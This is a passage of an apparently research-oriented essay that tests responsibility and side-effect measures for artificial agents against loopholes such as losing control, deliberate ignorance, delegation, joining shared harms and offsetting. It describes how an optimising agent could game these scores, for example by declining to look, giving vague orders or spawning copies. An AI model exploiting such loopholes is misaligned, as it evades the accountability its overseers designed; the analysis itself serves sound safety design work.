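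If the designer knows that a child falls in with probability 0.1, throwing the pole away contributes 0.1 on all four measures. Keeping it and standing by contributes 1 when a child falls in, which happens one time in ten, so both plans have an expected score of 0.1. The designer has to compare these averages, because comparing the scores from a single afternoon when a child fell in, 0.1 and 1, would make throwing the pole away look like a loophole when it isn't.

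Delay is a milder way to lose control. Heitzig and Hiller imagine someone who sees a stranger drowning and first finishes an ice cream, knowing there is some probability that the stranger will hold out that long. If that probability is 0.7, the delay adds 0.3 to the score even if the rescue succeeds, whereas a score based only on the result would be 0.

If the score resets between tasks, or the designer's decision tree begins with the emergency, the score still misses the agent's earlier decision. Also, if the designer has no probabilities, the agent gets the full risk-taking score of 1 for any loss of control, however remote the danger. For example, a robot that recharges its battery away from the lake scores 1 because it can't rescue anyone while it charges. The designer can avoid this by estimating how often children fall in, or by having a second robot take over the watch.

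### Deliberate ignorance

Suppose the robot has to pass a crate on the jetty, on the left or on the right. A child is sitting on one side, and the robot will hit the child if it goes that way. The robot can glance ahead to see which side is clear and go that way, or it can choose without looking. The table shows how the contribution of each step follows from the definitions.

| Step | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst-case likelihood | Risk taking | Negligence |
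|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't look | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Having looked, takes the clear side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Having looked, hits the child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses blindly, hits the child | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses blindly, misses the child | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Not looking contributes 0 under risk taking because the measure uses the best action for each scenario separately. If the child is on the left, the blind robot can still go right, and if the child is on the right, it can still go left. A safe action remains in each scenario, even though the robot doesn't know which one it is. A robot without a pole has no safe action left once a child falls in. Risk taking therefore counts throwing away an option against an agent immediately, but counts throwing away knowledge only when the agent acts.

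The blind choice then contributes 1 under risk taking, because the child could be on either side. Under negligence it contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because the other side is just as risky. A robot that minimises negligence therefore won't look if looking carries a penalty of even 0.01, and if the child is equally likely to be on either side, it hits the child half the time.

This result for negligence is new. Heitzig and Hiller discuss the same tree but don't report its negligence score. In their version, humanity in the 1970s doesn't know whether the danger is global warming or an ice age, and can find out before choosing its emissions. They observe that the worst-case measure seems to reward ignorance, since it gives 0 to someone who had no way to know. Once they add the option to learn, declining it contributes 1, and the risk-taking measure gives the same totals.

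They identify the weakness in general terms. One of their axioms requires that adding ambiguity should never lower forward-looking responsibility, because otherwise an agent might prefer to leave ambiguity in place. Of the four measures, only the one based on risk taking satisfies this axiom.

The loophole also applies to failures to communicate. Suppose the unknown is which way another car will swerve instead of where the child is, and a car can find out by radio instead of by looking. If two cars leave their radios off and crash, both score 0 for negligence.

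One way to penalize an agent for failing to look is to add the worst-case contribution for any decision about whether to gather information. This raises the blind robot's total under negligence from 0 to 1. The addition doesn't suit risk taking, because the total would be 2 for a single child.

The other way is to measure negligence over whole plans, by taking the total risk of the agent's plan and subtracting the smallest total risk that any plan could have guaranteed from the start. In the crate example, looking and then choosing safely has a total risk of 0, so the blind plan scores 1 − 0 = 1. If two cars have no radios, every plan has a risk of 1, so each car scores 1 − 1 = 0. Ignorance therefore excuses an agent only if the agent could not have avoided it. But this works only if the plan begins before the agent's first chance to look. Otherwise, a robot that covered its camera the night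 before would get the same score as one that could never see.

Both repairs assign the full responsibility of 1, however little a glance was likely to reveal. Blameworthiness, which uses probabilities, gives a more proportionate score if the designer applies it to the decision not to look and predicts what the robot will do next. If the child is equally likely to be on either side, not looking raises the probability of hitting the child from 0 to 0.5. If the child is on the right with probability 0.99, a robot that doesn't look goes left, and not looking raises the probability by only 0.01. With a responsibility weight of 10, the robot looks if a glance lowers its utility by less than 5 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. The probabilities have to come from the designer, since a robot that uses its own may gain by keeping them vague.

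People use this loophole too. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Of 19 participants, 74% chose the equal split. Other participants also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but weren't told which option was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% of the 32 didn't. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

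These samples are small, and the experiment doesn't show that an artificial agent would behave the same way. Participants may have avoided looking so they could keep thinking of themselves as fair, but a planner doesn't need that motive. The robot avoids looking because the negligence formula assigns no value to looking, so the designer can find the problem by calculation.

### Delegation

In the delegation test, a second robot pushes the child only if the first orders it to, and it is free to refuse. The order therefore doesn't guarantee a push, so it contributes 0 to the guaranteed likelihood. It contributes 1 under the other three measures because the second robot might obey. Heitzig and Hiller get the same pattern for a group that orders one of its members to act, and they think holding the group responsible as well fits most people's intuition.

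Rules that divide responsibility do worse. The push happens only if the first robot gives the order and the second obeys, so each robot's Shapley share is 0.5. The first robot therefore halves its score by ordering the push instead of pushing the child itself. A separate cap for each robot has a similar fault if an agent can start copies of itself, because each copy gets its own cap.

Vague orders are harder to catch. Suppose the first robot must use a helper and can give it careful or vague instructions. If the helper is free to do anything, there is one scenario in which it causes harm only after careful instructions and another in which it causes harm only after vague ones. Both orders therefore score 1 on risk taking and 0 on negligence, so the robot has no reason to be careful. Hiller and colleagues object to using probabilities for other agents, but their objection is weaker when the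 helper is software that the designer can run a thousand times. If the helper causes harm in 80% of runs after vague instructions and 10% after careful ones, the designer can model it as a chance node. The vague order then contributes 0.7 and the careful one 0.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating a choice protects people from blame. In groups of four, one participant could choose how to allocate points or delegate the choice to a second participant. The fair allocation gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave the first two participants 9 each and the other two 1 each. The other two could then pay to reduce other participants' earnings. When the first participant had delegated and the second had chosen the unfair allocation, most of the punishment fell on the second. The first participant also delegated more often when punishment was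 possible.

Bartling and Fischbacher found that a measure of how much each person had raised the probability of the unfair result predicted punishment better than measures based on results or intentions. This is some evidence that contribution measures describe how people assign blame. But an agent trained to minimise the blame that people assign would learn that it is blamed less for ordering a harmful act than for carrying it out.

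*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they told a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. They did not have to tell the machine to lie, so this case is close to the vague order.

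People did the delegating in these studies, so the results are weak evidence about machines that delegate, but better evidence about machines as helpers. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, language models were more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so a designer should measure how often the helper in use refuses such instructions.

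### Sharing a harm

An agent can also join in a harm that others seem likely to cause anyway. In the sharing test, each factory has enough waste to kill the fish and can't see what the other does. Because the other factory might dump its waste, the worst-case likelihood that the fish die is already 1 before a factory chooses, so dumping contributes 0. The worst-case measure therefore can't simply replace risk taking, even though it handles ignorance well. Shapley shares also fail this test, because a factory's share falls from 1 to 0.5 when the second factory joins in.

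In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested people's willingness to take part in a harm that others might cause anyway. In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to accept money in return for having one mouse killed. In another, eight participants decided at the same time, and eight mice died if at least one participant agreed. A larger share agreed in the groups, and in a second experiment participants were more likely to agree the less they thought their own choice mattered.

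The responsibility measures give different results for this design. If each of the other seven people agrees with probability p, one person's agreement raises the expected number of deaths by 8(1 − p)⁷. With p = 0.1 that is 3.8 mice, compared with the one mouse at stake for someone deciding alone. With p = 0.5 it is 0.06, even though the mice die 99.6% of the time if all eight people agree with that probability. Blameworthiness, scored separately for each mouse, therefore deters a member of a group less than a person alone once p is above about 0.26. Risk taking gives each person who agrees a score of 8, however likely the others are to agree.

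Dana, Weber and Kuang also had participants decide in pairs, where the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. Of 20 participants, 65% chose the unfair split, compared with 26% of those deciding alone. So people behaved worse in groups both when one person could cause the harm and when one person could prevent it. Neither experiment involved artificial agents. Whether an artificial agent behaves worse in a group depends on which measure it minimises and, for blameworthiness, on what it expects the others to do.

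### Offsetting

Offsetting is the opposite of repairing a harm. The agent undoes something good because its score treats any change to the world as a fault. Researchers met this problem in work on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent causes while doing its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study rewards of the form

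task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the size of the penalty. This spares the designer from listing every bad outcome, but the choice of baseline creates incentives of its own.

In one example, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty were 1 for each of 18 remaining steps, the agent would lose 18 by leaving the vase safe. It would score higher by collecting the 50 and then putting the vase back on the belt.

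Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in this small simulated world and scaled their performance so that 1 meant saving the vase and 0 meant putting it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the do-nothing baseline, two of the penalties that also counted reversible changes lowered the score to 0, because they taught the agent to put the vase back and let it break.

Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this, but the agent then scores badly for every change it fails to prevent. In a second world, a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents with two of the three kinds of penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. They had the same reason to interfere as the robot that drags swimmers out of the lake.

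The 2018 solution was a stepwise baseline, which compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and putting it back doesn't cancel the penalty. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. In the paper's tests, the agent saved the vase under every penalty that used this baseline. The paper also describes a limitation, using the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

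In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a more serious problem. In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. They therefore recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start, where the vase stays intact, because this gives the agent a reason to close the door.

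This brings back the risk of offsetting. The 2020 method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable by default. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in a world without chance, this method creates the same incentives as the earlier relative reachability penalty, which compares how easily the agent can reach other states. With discounting and a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, that penalty was one of the penalties that made the agent put the vase back. The conflict is hard to avoid because closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both move the world closer to what would have happened without the agent.

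| Action | Stepwise baseline | Baseline from the start | Contribution to "a vase breaks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the saved vase back on the belt | Penalised | Rewarded by a lower penalty | 1 |
| Leaves the door open | No further penalty | Penalised | 1 |

The contribution measures pass both tests. Taking the vase off the belt contributes 0, and putting it back and leaving it there contributes 1. Opening the door contributes 0 while the agent can still close it, and walking away contributes 1. But the measures require the designer to mark a broken vase as undesirable in advance, and side-effect penalties were meant to make that unnecessary.

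Whether harm-penalised utility penalises an agent for undoing a rescue depends on the default used for comparison. Suppose a robot rescues a child who has fallen into water, then drops the child back in. If the default is to do nothing from the start, the child is in the water either way and the harm is 0. If the designer applies the default to each action separately, dropping the child counts as a harm. A designer can also use the task reward to remove the incentive to undo a rescue. In the vase example, the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt and keeps the reward if it puts the vase back. If it earned the 50 only for a vase that was still intact at the end, it would lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalty.
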